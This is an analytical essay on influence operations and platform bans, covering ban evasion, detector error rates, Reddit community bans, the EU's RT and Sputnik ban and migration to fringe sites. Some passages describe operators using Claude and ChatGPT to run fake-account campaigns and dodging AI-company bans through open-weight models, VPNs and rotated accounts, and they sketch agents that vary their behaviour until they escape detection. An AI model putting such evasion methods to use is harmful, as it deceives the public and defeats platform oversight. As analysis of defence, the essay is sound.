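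The pause in January is harder to interpret because Meta gives no cause for it. The operators may have run out of accounts, lost a contract, or stopped to prepare for Hungary. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* shows how easily people misread a sudden silence. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones hit data centers belonging to the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet in Western political communities. The chart that people cited most often measured automated web traffic from Yandex, most of which comes from its search crawler. In communities around Germany's AfD party, Graphika counted 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question and 42,040 a week earlier. That was a 4% drop, and the count had recently changed by as much as 38% from one Sunday to the next. Doppelganger's silence lasted much longer, but its timing alone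 doesn't show that enforcement caused it.

Meta is also judging its own defenses when it concludes that steady pressure on operators "degrades the quality of their campaigns" and reduces their reach. The conclusion is plausible, and the Iranians' hasty comment accounts are consistent with it. But the August report has no figures for how many Doppelganger ads got through or how many people saw them, and Meta has only a limited view of what the same operators achieve on other platforms.

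### What a count of removed accounts measures

In late August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. The company said 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*).

According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for the posts that X attributed to Chinese bots, using a hashtag from X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had suspended each account after two or three posts. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said, but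 X's announcement drew 3.2 million views.

Removal had worked very well on the accounts Linvill found, and it had happened seven months before the announcement. OpenAI had exposed the same campaign in June, when Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that it had gained little traction. X named no accounts or operators, gave no reach figures, and hasn't said what the other 199,800 accounts posted. Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data-center propaganda came from a technology company with an interest in building data centers. Elon Musk, who owns X, also owns companies that depend on data centers.

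A count of removed accounts depends on both how many the operator made and how many the platform caught, and accounts are cheap enough that the count can be enormous even if nobody read the posts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identifies 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts, of which X had already suspended 96.79%. X had also suspended 22% of a sample of 57,200 accounts that showed no coordination. Because X doesn't publish its reasons, outsiders can't tell how many of those suspensions were mistakes. Counts of removed operations can also be too low, because operators design their operations to stay secret, as *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes.

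Engagement is more informative. DiResta describes six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. They produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. Some operations do better. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) estimates how far posts could spread through retweet networks. Coordinated accounts had limited influence in data from the 2019 UK election, but in several state-backed campaigns they matched or beat accounts chosen for their central position in the network. These estimates don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

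### Bans by AI companies

AI companies can ban the accounts that operators use to write their posts. They also see what the operators asked for, which social media platforms don't. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes users who wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and requested posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. X would have seen only the finished posts.

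Anthropic traced the 70 news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that seems to have worked for whichever political side paid. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and promoted them through more than 300 X accounts. Anthropic also found a company in Istanbul using Claude to build software for influencing Malaysian politics. The software ran about 1,000 fake X accounts, giving each a period of ordinary activity before use and regularly renewing its cookies and internet address. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic banned both customers and found no evidence that either campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

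Banning an operator from Claude leaves the operation's websites and social media accounts in place. Software Claude has already written keeps running, although any part that calls on Claude for new text would need another model. Operators also use VPNs, foreign phone numbers and third-party services to hide, and they rotate accounts.

Operators can also switch to an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no company can see the prompts or close the account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen this happen after its safeguards or bans got in the way, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). He was discussing surveillance cases, such as Mali's, where the government ended up running its system locally with other models. But nothing about influence operations makes the switch harder, and the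 agent-run campaigns that The New York Times reported already used open models.

Bans by AI companies therefore probably add little to the cost of a post. They help more by providing information, such as the lead that Meta followed to the Burke Institute.

### How quickly operators return

Some of the best data on individual ban evasion comes from Wikipedia. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, matched 8,551 banned accounts with the next account that the same person opened. The median gap was about four days and 20 hours. The new accounts then lasted a median of 3.5 days, compared with 18 days for the original ones, though they made more edits per day. Someone who ran one account at a time and kept repeating these intervals would be active about 42% of the time:

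3.5 / (3.5 + 4.8) ≈ 0.42

About 32% of the replacement accounts outlasted the accounts they replaced. Their owners tended to choose less similar usernames and to swear a little less than before.

The study includes only people whom Wikipedia caught twice, so it misses the most successful evaders, and typical accounts probably last longer than those in its sample. The people it includes tended to return to the same pages and use similar vocabulary. A program trained on such traces usually ranked the right banned account first among its candidates. Niverthi and colleagues considered writing style a fairly robust clue because changing it takes mental effort, but a language model can change it with one line of instructions. The choice of pages should remain more useful, since an operator with a goal has to work on pages where that goal can be reached.

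Organized networks can prepare for removal. In *Information Operations in Turkey*, Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021) studied Twitter's removal of 7,340 accounts that it tied to Turkey's ruling party, which it announced in June 2020. They started from 13 live accounts that closely resembled the removed ones. Among the followers of these accounts and the accounts they followed, they found 7,973 created in 2020, of which Twitter had suspended 31% by December 2021. In January 2020, five months before the announcement, accounts from the old network interacted with the new ones 530 times, mostly by retweeting them, which would have helped pass their audience on to the new accounts. Some accounts were openly described as backups in their profiles.

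Merhi and colleagues found 169 pairs of accounts that looked like direct replacements. Using the same test, they found 151 pairs between two batches of Chinese accounts that Twitter had removed, but only 3 between two Russian batches. The 7,973 accounts surely include some real supporters of the party, so that total overstates how much of the network came back.

Other operators keep old accounts in reserve. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) reports that 65% of the bots still active had started operating a year or more after they were created. Many created in 2020 first became active around Twitter's purges in 2021 and 2022. An operator with such a reserve, or one like the 575,000 aging accounts Meta found in Pakistan, pays for replacements in advance and loses little time after a ban.

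Some operators give up after a takedown. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) tracks websites that sold denial-of-service attacks, which knock other sites offline with floods of traffic, after an international operation seized 48 of them in December 2022. Of these, 23 never returned, and the other 25 were back in a median of 19 hours. These sites were businesses that needed customers, so they are only loosely comparable to propaganda operations. But the result suggests that average return times can mislead, because some operators leave for good while others return within days. Nobody seems to have counted how many influence operations return and how many do not.

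### Does behavioral detection still work?

In its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta described its behavioral and technical defenses as robust against operations that use AI. It repeated the claim in August 2026 but warned that defenders probably won't keep their advantage indefinitely.

There is a good argument for Meta's position. AI makes text easy to produce, but it doesn't supply clean devices, phone numbers, internet addresses or payment cards. Agents working toward the same goal also have to promote the same things eventually, which leaves a pattern however well they write. Meta found the dormant accounts in Pakistan even though they had posted almost nothing to judge.

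The main weakness is still that Meta can describe only the networks it caught. Calculating the share a platform catches requires knowing how many accounts existed. The Zurich experiment on Reddit is a rare case where outsiders know that number, and Reddit caught 62% of the accounts within two weeks. Platforms could produce better figures by paying testers to run covert accounts and publishing the share their systems find.

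Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to vary their wording and timing. Agents could also learn from what gets caught. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents check whether security products detect its malware and rewrite it until it goes undetected. An influence operator could similarly give a thousand accounts different schedules, topics and habits, then copy the ones that survive. This would be slower than with malware, which attackers can test in private. Each failed trial would lose the operator an account, and a platform can delay its bans so that the operator can't tell which behavior exposed the account. Still, the Malaysian software had already automated the warm-up period and the changes of address.

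Fewer outside researchers are also checking takedowns. By DiResta's count, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations from 2019 to 2024. It has since closed, which she blames on political pressure. Twitter used to release the posts it removed, and the study of its Turkish takedown depended on them. X released no data with its August announcement, which DiResta describes as its first public takedown in years. She has a personal stake in the argument, but Linvill's work supports her, because without his archive the public would have had only X's figure of 200,000. Meta still shares removed posts with vetted researchers, which helps them study the networks it found but not the ones it missed.

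### The error arithmetic

Even a good detector can make many mistakes. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and 1% of them are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users. It will flag 900,000 fake accounts and 990,000 real people, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. The table keeps the same detector and changes only their share.

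| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500,000 | 950,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 900,000 | 990,000 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |

Accounts that belong to influence operations are much rarer than fake accounts in general, so a detector looking only for them is closer to the bottom row. If they made up 1% of accounts, the platform could wrongly flag only about one real user in 2,100 and still have 19 out of 20 flags be correct.

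Detectors that rely on text can mislabel many ordinary users. Merhi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize Turkish state-linked accounts by their tweets. Their reported scores imply that it mislabeled about 30% of ordinary Turkish users, and about 11% after further training.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That percentage is a share of everything people posted, including the vast majority that nobody flagged, so it doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. Meta puts the total at hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The figure covers posts, and Meta gives no equivalent for accounts, although its Oversight Board has agreed to review how the company disables them.

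A second test greatly reduces the errors if it uses different evidence. If the platform ran its 1.89 million flagged accounts through another test with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, 810,000 fakes and only 9,900 real people would be flagged again, so almost 99% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes are often related. Someone who travels a lot and uses a VPN may look suspicious on both location and device. A link to a known network, such as a shared payment method or hosting account, is more independent evidence, which is why network takedowns are usually safer than automated bans.

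### When to remove and when to restrict

Whether to remove an account depends on the probability that it is fake and on what a mistake would cost. Let p be that probability. Let B be the harm that removing a fake account prevents, over and above what a milder step would prevent, and H the extra harm that removal does to a real person. Removal is the better choice when p·B is greater than (1 − p)·H, which means:

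p > H / (H + B)

If the two harms are equal, the platform needs to be more than 50% sure before removing an account. If wrongly removing a person is 20 times as bad as the other harm, it needs to be more than 95% sure. The two independent tests together meet both thresholds, but the single detector, with 48% of its flags correct, meets neither.

For accounts that don't meet the standard for removal, the platform can limit posting or ask for proof that a person is using the account. If 95% of the 990,000 wrongly flagged people passed such a check, 49,500 would still be restricted, so the platform would also need a working appeals process.

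Removal is easiest to justify when accounts have no real owners, as when a script made them in bulk, or when investigators have tied them to a network by evidence other than their opinions. Closing such a network all at once makes sense because accounts left behind can send followers to replacements, as the Turkish ones seem to have done. When the only evidence is that an account posts constantly for one party, a milder step is better, since many real people do that.

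In many cases, a few covert operators are among the genuine members of a forum or Page. It is then best to remove only the operators, and Meta changed its rules in 2025 partly to make that easier.

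## Banning communities, prominent figures and state media

Some bans target people and organizations that operate openly, such as hateful forums, famous provocateurs and foreign state broadcasters. Researchers know more about these bans than about takedowns of covert networks, because the audiences mostly kept posting afterwards. The findings are most relevant to covert campaigns that also depend on a community or a familiar name.

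### Reddit's 2015 bans

On June 10, 2015, Reddit closed several forums under a new anti-harassment policy. One was r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers shared pictures of overweight people to ridicule them. That August, Reddit closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000 subscribers. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) used more than 100 million posts to find out what the members did next. They paired everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum with a user of other forums the members liked, whose account had a similar age, number of posts and score from other users' votes.

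| Group | Users | Stopped posting after the ban | Deleted their account |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate members | 22,211 | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Their matched users | 22,211 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| r/CoonTown members | 3,347 | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Their matched users | 3,347 | 15.7% | 13.4% |

Members who stayed on Reddit posted about as much as the users they were matched with. Posting fell in both groups that summer, partly because Reddit fired a popular employee in July and moderators closed 2,278 forums in protest. An abandoned account doesn't prove that its owner left Reddit, since people can have several accounts.

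To measure hateful language, the researchers found the 100 words most distinctive of each forum and kept only those that people mostly used as hate speech, which left 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. Before the bans, members used these words far more than matched users did. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. With the unfiltered 100-word lists, it shrank by 82% and 59%, respectively.

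These figures probably overstate how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that earlier studies of Reddit bans did not separate changes in behavior from the direct effect of deleting a forum. The 2015 count seems to include what members wrote inside the two forums before Reddit closed them, so it would have dropped even if nobody wrote differently elsewhere. The word lists also came from the forums' vocabulary, which people had less reason to use once the forums were gone.

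The results for other forums avoid some of this problem. Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified 1,201 forums where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting after the ban, and 275 for r/CoonTown. Neither the newcomers nor the existing members of those forums used hate words at a significantly higher rate afterwards. But newcomers who doubled their posting while using hate words at the same rate would have written twice as many of them.

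Members also created copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2 right after the ban, but within a few weeks Reddit had closed them or they had died out. Others regrouped on Voat, a similar site with looser rules.

### The mass ban of June 2020

On June 29, 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, Reddit prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums at once, including r/The_Donald, which it had earlier quarantined, and r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum. Reddit didn't ban the members. Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied what those members did elsewhere on the site, as did Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*.

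| | Cima and colleagues | Di Lizia and Shevchenko |
|---|---|---|
| Banned forums | The 15 most popular | 112, all with more than 100 daily users |
| Affected users | 16,828 who commented every month from December 2019 to March 2020 | 189,950 who commented at least once from January to March 2020 |
| Comparison | About 17,000 users of r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics | All other Reddit users; for some estimates, also users of similar forums that Reddit left open |
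| Left Reddit | 15.6%, against about 2% of the comparison group | No visible difference |
| Language of those who stayed | Average toxicity 4.1% lower | About 20% fewer slurs |

The studies disagree about who left partly because they sampled different users. Cima and colleagues followed regulars, who had the most to lose. They also counted users as having left if they had posted elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before the ban and did not post at all in the seven months after it, so someone who quit Reddit in April would be counted as leaving because of a ban in June. Di Lizia and Shevchenko included many people who had commented in a banned forum only a few times, and casual users come and go whatever a platform does. For the most committed quarter of their sample, the share of users who disappeared in a given week differed from the rest of Reddit by no more than half a percentage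 point, though a gap of that size could add up to several points over a few months. It seems likely that some regulars left because of the ban and that most other members did not.

The studies' findings on activity are more consistent than they first appear. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that the most committed members commented more in the rest of Reddit after the ban, by 10% according to their introduction and about 5% according to their results section. The whole increase came from users of left-wing forums, who commented about 15% more, while commenting by users of right-wing forums didn't change. The raw counts in Cima and colleagues fit this pattern. Regulars of r/ChapoTrapHouse made 80% as many comments elsewhere on Reddit as before, compared with 72% for the comparison group and 56% for regulars of r/The_Donald, many of whom had a new site to go to.

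The Cima study used a program called Detoxify to score the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.147 to 0.141 among people who stayed and barely changed in the comparison group. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary analysis without the comparison group, had reported a 6.6% reduction. About 5% of those who stayed became much more toxic: their scores rose by more than 0.1, or over 70% of the average before the ban. These users posted little and got little response. Scores also became slightly more variable in the comparison group, so some of the large changes are probably ordinary fluctuation.

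Di Lizia and Shevchenko looked for slurs in 1.86 billion comments, leaving out everything written in the banned forums. They estimate that the ban led affected users to write 0.384 fewer slurs per 1,000 comments. The 20% figure comes from dividing this by 1.86, the average for all users in the sample. The affected users' own average over the year was 3.81, so by that standard the reduction was closer to 10%. The reduction remained when they compared comments under the same post, which suggests that people changed how they wrote rather than just moving to politer forums. The change took about ten weeks to reach full size. They think that members had been carrying the habits of the banned forums into other discussions, and that those habits faded once the forums closed.

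They also checked whether the old communities had regrouped elsewhere on Reddit by measuring how often former members replied to one another. These replies rose briefly, probably because people were discussing the ban, then returned to their earlier trend.

### Banned influencers and organizations

Banning a famous person from a platform does not remove their audience. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, studied 165 bans of 101 people between 2016 and 2021, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. They found the cases through Reddit posts about bans and confirmed each one in news reports. They measured attention by Google searches for each person and visits to the person's Wikipedia page, which, unlike post counts on one platform, also capture interest that moves to other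 sites. They compared each banned person with others who were banned later.

After 12 months, the bans had reduced Google searches by an estimated 63% (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and Wikipedia visits by 43% (24% to 57%). Temporary bans also reduced attention.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that their estimate of how much a ban reduces attention is a lower bound, because bans usually follow controversies, which would push later attention up. But platforms may also tend to ban people at the height of their fame, when attention would have faded anyway, and then the estimate would be too high. The sample includes only people famous enough to have a Wikipedia page and measurable search traffic, so it contains nobody like the invented analysts of the Burke Institute. Search traffic also doesn't distinguish critics from fans.

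Studies of followers have found similar effects. Donald Trump's followers became less toxic on Twitter after the company banned his account in January 2021, according to a study by Müller and Schwarz described in *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026). Jhaver and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter's bans of three other influencers. According to Cima and colleagues' summary of the results, people talked less about the influencers and their supporters became less toxic overall, although some supporters became much more active and more toxic.

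Trump's ban was part of a larger removal. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter closed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) followed a panel of more than 500,000 active Twitter users. They found that misinformation also fell among the removed accounts' followers, and that many other people who had spread misinformation left Twitter on their own. The researchers couldn't estimate how much of this the removals caused, because the attack changed what people were posting in the same days.

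Facebook's removals of hate organizations are easier to interpret because they happened at different times. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), written by Meta employees, examined six of them. In each, Facebook removed an organization's known members, and the researchers tracked the people who had engaged with the organization. On average, this audience saw and wrote less hateful content afterwards. Those closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash at first but later became less involved too.

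### The EU ban on RT and Sputnik

On March 2, 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik from television, the internet and social media, and platforms had to carry out the ban.

Caesmann and colleagues studied what other people posted after the ban on the outlets. They collected 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 users and had a language model label each one as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian. The users were in Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy, where the ban applied, and in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where people could still read the outlets on Twitter.

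About 6% of the users were "connected", meaning they had interacted with RT or Sputnik, or with somebody who had. The researchers used a triple difference, which adds another comparison to the difference-in-differences method. For example, pro-Russian posting might fall by 30% among connected users in the EU and by 10% among unconnected ones, while both groups in the other two countries fall by 5%. The extra drop among connected users would then be 20 points inside the EU and zero outside it, giving an estimated effect of 20 points. Changes that affect everyone in the EU, or all connected users everywhere, cancel out.

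Pro-Russian posts among connected EU users fell by an estimated 21.7%. In a simpler comparison of all EU users with all users outside the EU, pro-Russian posts fell by 13.6%, while the total number of tweets about the war fell by 6.7%. Very little of the fall in pro-Russian posts came from the loss of links to the outlets, since posts that never named RT or Sputnik fell by 13.1%.

Other accounts didn't fill the gap either. Users who had posted pro-Russian content on at least four of the eight days before the ban cut back by 14.5%, and their posts didn't attract more engagement. Caesmann and colleagues suggest that RT and Sputnik had been setting the agenda by giving supporters stories to repeat and showing which ones had the Kremlin's approval. The outlets kept publishing for readers elsewhere, so the researchers could still see which topics RT and Sputnik covered most each day. After the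 ban, the share of EU users' tweets on those topics fell by 17%, while the range of subjects they posted about stayed about the same.

The study covers only two weeks after the ban, because the UK blocked the outlets on March 18. RT and Sputnik may also have focused more on countries where people could still read them. Mentions of them outside the EU rose by about a third, and if that encouraged more pro-Russian posting there, the comparison would make the ban look more effective than it was.

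An earlier version of this research, by Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024), was less encouraging. It measured how strongly English-language tweets leaned toward Russia and found that the effect on people who had interacted with the outlets faded within two weeks. It also suggested, from a small number of accounts, that the most active pro-Russian users might have posted more. The 2026 version, which uses a different measure and sample, finds no evidence that such users replaced the outlets' content. Neither version can show what happened over the following months.

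In *Blocking the information war?*, Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij (2024) compared link sharing in the three months before and after the ban on RT and Sputnik, using 492 public Facebook groups in nine EU countries that regularly shared links to fringe media. Links to RT and Sputnik collapsed, while links to other pro-Russian websites stayed largely flat. A few of these sites, such as Donbass Insider, were shared more but remained marginal.

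These groups got around the ban mainly through Telegram. Among the 50 Telegram channels the groups shared most, the number spreading pro-Russian claims about Ukraine rose from 7 to 14. Links to alternative platforms overall stayed at about the same level, so the groups seem to have changed what they shared from Telegram rather than how much. The war could explain some of this change, since the study counted a channel as pro-Russian if it posted even one such claim in the weeks after the ban, and it had no comparison group outside the EU.

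RT also set up mirror sites, which carry the same articles at another address. One mirror of its English site was named "swentr", which is "rtnews" backwards. Santos Okholm and colleagues counted links to the mirrors they had found as RT links, so those mirrors did little to keep the articles circulating in the Facebook groups. The researchers compiled their list of mirrors in spring 2023 and may have missed some.

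*Banning RT and Sputnik Across Europe*, from ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, describes other workarounds. RT's German service opened accounts on the Russian network VK and the video site Odysee, and used Odysee to direct people to copycat accounts on mainstream platforms. Far-right Telegram users told one another how to reach RT's site through a VPN or the Tor browser. ISD also lists Twitter accounts aligned with the Chinese Communist Party that appeared to be fake.

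Someone who wants to read RT can follow such instructions, but a person who used to run into its articles on Facebook probably won't bother. Santos Okholm and colleagues cite a similar finding that Chinese censorship of Wikipedia had the least effect on frequent readers and the most on people who came across the pages by chance.

Bans can also be politically damaging. In 2025 Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in France, Germany and Italy and told half of them about the EU's ban. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media 0.09 standard deviations lower, which is weak evidence of a small effect. A state that openly bans an outlet can expect some criticism of this kind, but a platform that removes fake accounts avoids it unless it removes real people by mistake.

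### What a ban takes from an automated operation

These bans worked partly by cutting members off from one another. Members of a banned forum know one another by username and may have no other way to get in touch. To rebuild, enough of them have to find the same new place at about the same time, and Reddit kept closing replacement forums before that happened.

A ban doesn't scatter automated accounts the way it can scatter a human community. An operator who runs 200 agents keeps a list of them, along with their instructions and history, and can start 200 new accounts that coordinate from the first day. The fall in slurs after bans on human communities doesn't carry over to agents either, because they write what their operator tells them to.

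Regrouping is detectable, though. Di Lizia and Shevchenko measured how often former members replied to one another, and the same test would also work on suspected replacements for a removed network. Agents could avoid detection by never interacting, but then they couldn't boost one another's posts as the Israeli network's fake accounts did.

An operation with real followers has more to lose. In the cost formula, v (real views per post) has two parts:

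v = r·F + w

When a page is banned, its operator loses the page's real followers, but a replacement page can still get views from strangers who come across its posts elsewhere, for example under somebody else's popular video. Suppose a page has 2,000 real followers, 5% of them see each post, and strangers add five views, for a total of 105. A replacement page with no followers would get only the five views from strangers, so if it costs the same to run, each real view costs 21 times as much. Banning an account that only comments on other people's posts would cost its operator little more than the price of buying the account.

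Followers are also expensive to replace. The network in France and Spain spent about 12 cents on advertising per follower, so 2,000 followers would cost about $240. If the page lasts 30 days and publishes 20 posts a day, K is about $0.0038, seven times the $0.00053 for the comment-only account in the earlier example. An operator who expects a quick removal therefore has good reason to use other people's audiences instead of building one, unless a view from a loyal follower is worth far more than a view from a stranger.

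In one respect, a ban can do more damage to a successful fake persona than to a real celebrity, because the persona's operator can't easily keep using its trusted name. After platforms banned Alex Jones, he kept his name, and his fans could search for him elsewhere. A covert operator who reuses a banned persona's name makes the new account easier for investigators to find, and one who chooses a new name starts with no reputation.

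RT and Sputnik gave their supporters stories to share and showed them which ones the Kremlin wanted repeated. Language models have probably made the first service less important. A supporter who lost access to RT's stories in March 2022 had to find or write others, but anyone can now generate a hundred in a few minutes. A model still can't identify which stories the Kremlin wants repeated on a given day unless somebody supplies that information. A ban on an official outlet might therefore disrupt coordination among independent supporters, though it would do little to agents that receive their instructions directly from the state.

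Direct evidence about automated accounts is scarce. Caesmann and colleagues cite a study by Morales (2020) of bots that retweeted the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. After Twitter banned them, discussion on the platform became more critical of him. Those bots only repeated a president's own posts, so the result may not apply to agents that pose as ordinary citizens and argue with people. Both studies of the 2020 Reddit ban measured how people reacted, so they excluded accounts that looked automated, such as those that posted two comments at the same moment. Several teams have studied Twitter's mass bans of coordinated networks, but according to Cima and colleagues, they focused on the difficult task of finding comparable accounts and did not measure the bans' effects.

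In the best-documented recent cases, AI-written comments mostly appeared in communities that the operators did not run. If Reddit had closed r/changemyview during the Zurich experiment, its members would have lost their forum, and the researchers could have moved any accounts not yet banned to another subreddit the same day.

Banning a whole community or brand makes more sense when the operator built it, as the Internet Research Agency built Blacktivist. The operator then loses an audience that took months to gather. An operator can limit this loss by spreading its audience across many brands. Anthropic traced 70 news sites to one French agency, and closing one of them would have done the agency very little harm.

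## Migration to other platforms and outlets

A ban applies only on the platform that imposes it. Reddit can close a forum, but it can't stop the members from opening their own website or joining a fringe platform, a smaller site with few rules. Anyone who judges a ban only by what happens on Reddit may miss a community that has grown or become more extreme elsewhere. People who run influence operations also move between sites, but they do so for different reasons and leave different things behind.

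### Two forums that built their own sites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver et al., 2021) used about 6.4 million posts to compare two communities' last 120 days on Reddit with their first 120 days on their new sites. The communities were r/The_Donald and r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believed their looks doomed them to rejection.

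Members of r/The_Donald had talked about leaving since 2017. After Reddit quarantined the forum in June 2019, its moderators built a backup site, thedonald.win, and advertised it in pinned posts. Most members stayed until February 26, 2020, when Reddit removed several moderators and stopped most users from posting. Reddit gave r/Incels less warning, banning it in November 2017, two weeks after quarantining it. A core member then created incels.co, and others organized the move on the chat service Discord.

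The researchers fitted one straight line to the daily figures before each move and another to those after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side. The table compares the two lines' values on the day of the move.

| Daily figure | r/The_Donald, on Reddit | thedonald.win | r/Incels, on Reddit | incels.co |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 26,650 | 12,234 | 4,840 | 2,189 |
| People posting | 7,593 | 2,819 | 960 | 183 |
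| Newcomers | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |

Posts in both communities fell by more than half, and the number of people posting fell even more. r/Incels also lost nearly all its newcomers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the losses to the fact that Reddit users can easily come across a forum on Reddit but have to go looking for a separate website.

The people who remained posted more each, by about one post a day on thedonald.win and seven on incels.co. To check whether the bans had energized a dedicated core, the researchers tracked 8,651 people on thedonald.win and 286 on incels.co who had kept their Reddit usernames. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and after the move they typically posted less, about 57% as much as before in the first group and 69% in the second. The most active quarter fell to about 25% of their earlier output, while the least active quarter at least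 doubled theirs. Some of that pattern would appear in any group sorted by past activity, since unusually busy or quiet periods rarely last.

The communities differed more in what they wrote. The researchers used Perspective, Google software that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, to measure toxicity in posts that mentioned a community's favorite targets, such as Democrats or feminists. On thedonald.win, the share of these posts that scored as toxic jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. The overall share then gradually fell, but it did not decline significantly among people who had kept their usernames. Their share of toxic posts rose by about a third. On incels.co, toxicity did not change significantly.

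Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that r/The_Donald's users became more toxic because they were no longer under Reddit's moderation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because incels.co was outside it too. The increase on thedonald.win remained when the researchers excluded the period after George Floyd's killing, but the move also coincided with the start of the pandemic and an election campaign. Some former r/Incels members had gathered in another Reddit forum, r/Braincels, so the people on incels.co were only part of the old community.

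Members of other banned forums also became less active when they moved. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* compares six months on Reddit with six months on Voat, a similar site, for users of r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, and r/fatpeoplehate. Both heavy and light posters generally wrote less on Voat.

### Gettr and Parler

Banned individuals may depend on a fringe platform more than other users do. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared two groups of verified users on Gettr, a Twitter imitation that opened in July 2021: 454 whom Twitter had banned and 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others. The others were still interested in social media, with 69% active on Twitter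 each day.

In January 2022, Twitter banned the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, and the podcast host Joe Rogan opened a Gettr account in protest. Many of their supporters followed. Rogan criticized Gettr and left ten days later, and many other users left too. Half of the ordinary users who had joined in July 2021 were inactive after 216 days, compared with 68 days for those who joined in January. Banned users who had joined in July did not leave any faster after Rogan's departure. People who could go back to Twitter did so, which suggests that the bans gave Gettr its most reliable members.

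The study found little sign that Gettr made people more abusive. Users with accounts on both sites had a median toxicity score of 0.04 on Gettr and 0.09 on Twitter. Their tweets were more toxic when they mentioned accounts they tended to quote with comments rather than repost, a group that included many Democrats. Gettr had a politically uniform audience and few opponents to attack. However, the study's published version, *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, cites an earlier analysis which found that people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab. The Gettr samples consisted of verified accounts, whose owners may have been more careful than ordinary users.

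A small fringe site can matter politically. Mekacher and colleagues found that the structure of Gettr's Portuguese-language network changed in the run-up to the January 2023 riots in Brasília, though their analysis doesn't establish that Gettr contributed to the riots.

Closing a fringe platform seems to achieve less than closing a forum on a mainstream one. Parler, which was popular with Trump supporters, went offline from January 11 to February 25, 2021, after Amazon stopped hosting it in response to the Capitol attack. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels tracking the online activity of 112,705 Americans. Overall activity on fringe social media rose while Parler was down, and Gab and Rumble, a video site, did well. Parler's own users were no less active on fringe platforms than before.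 They had already found one fringe site and could easily find another, while a Reddit user who lost r/Incels had to learn that incels.co existed.

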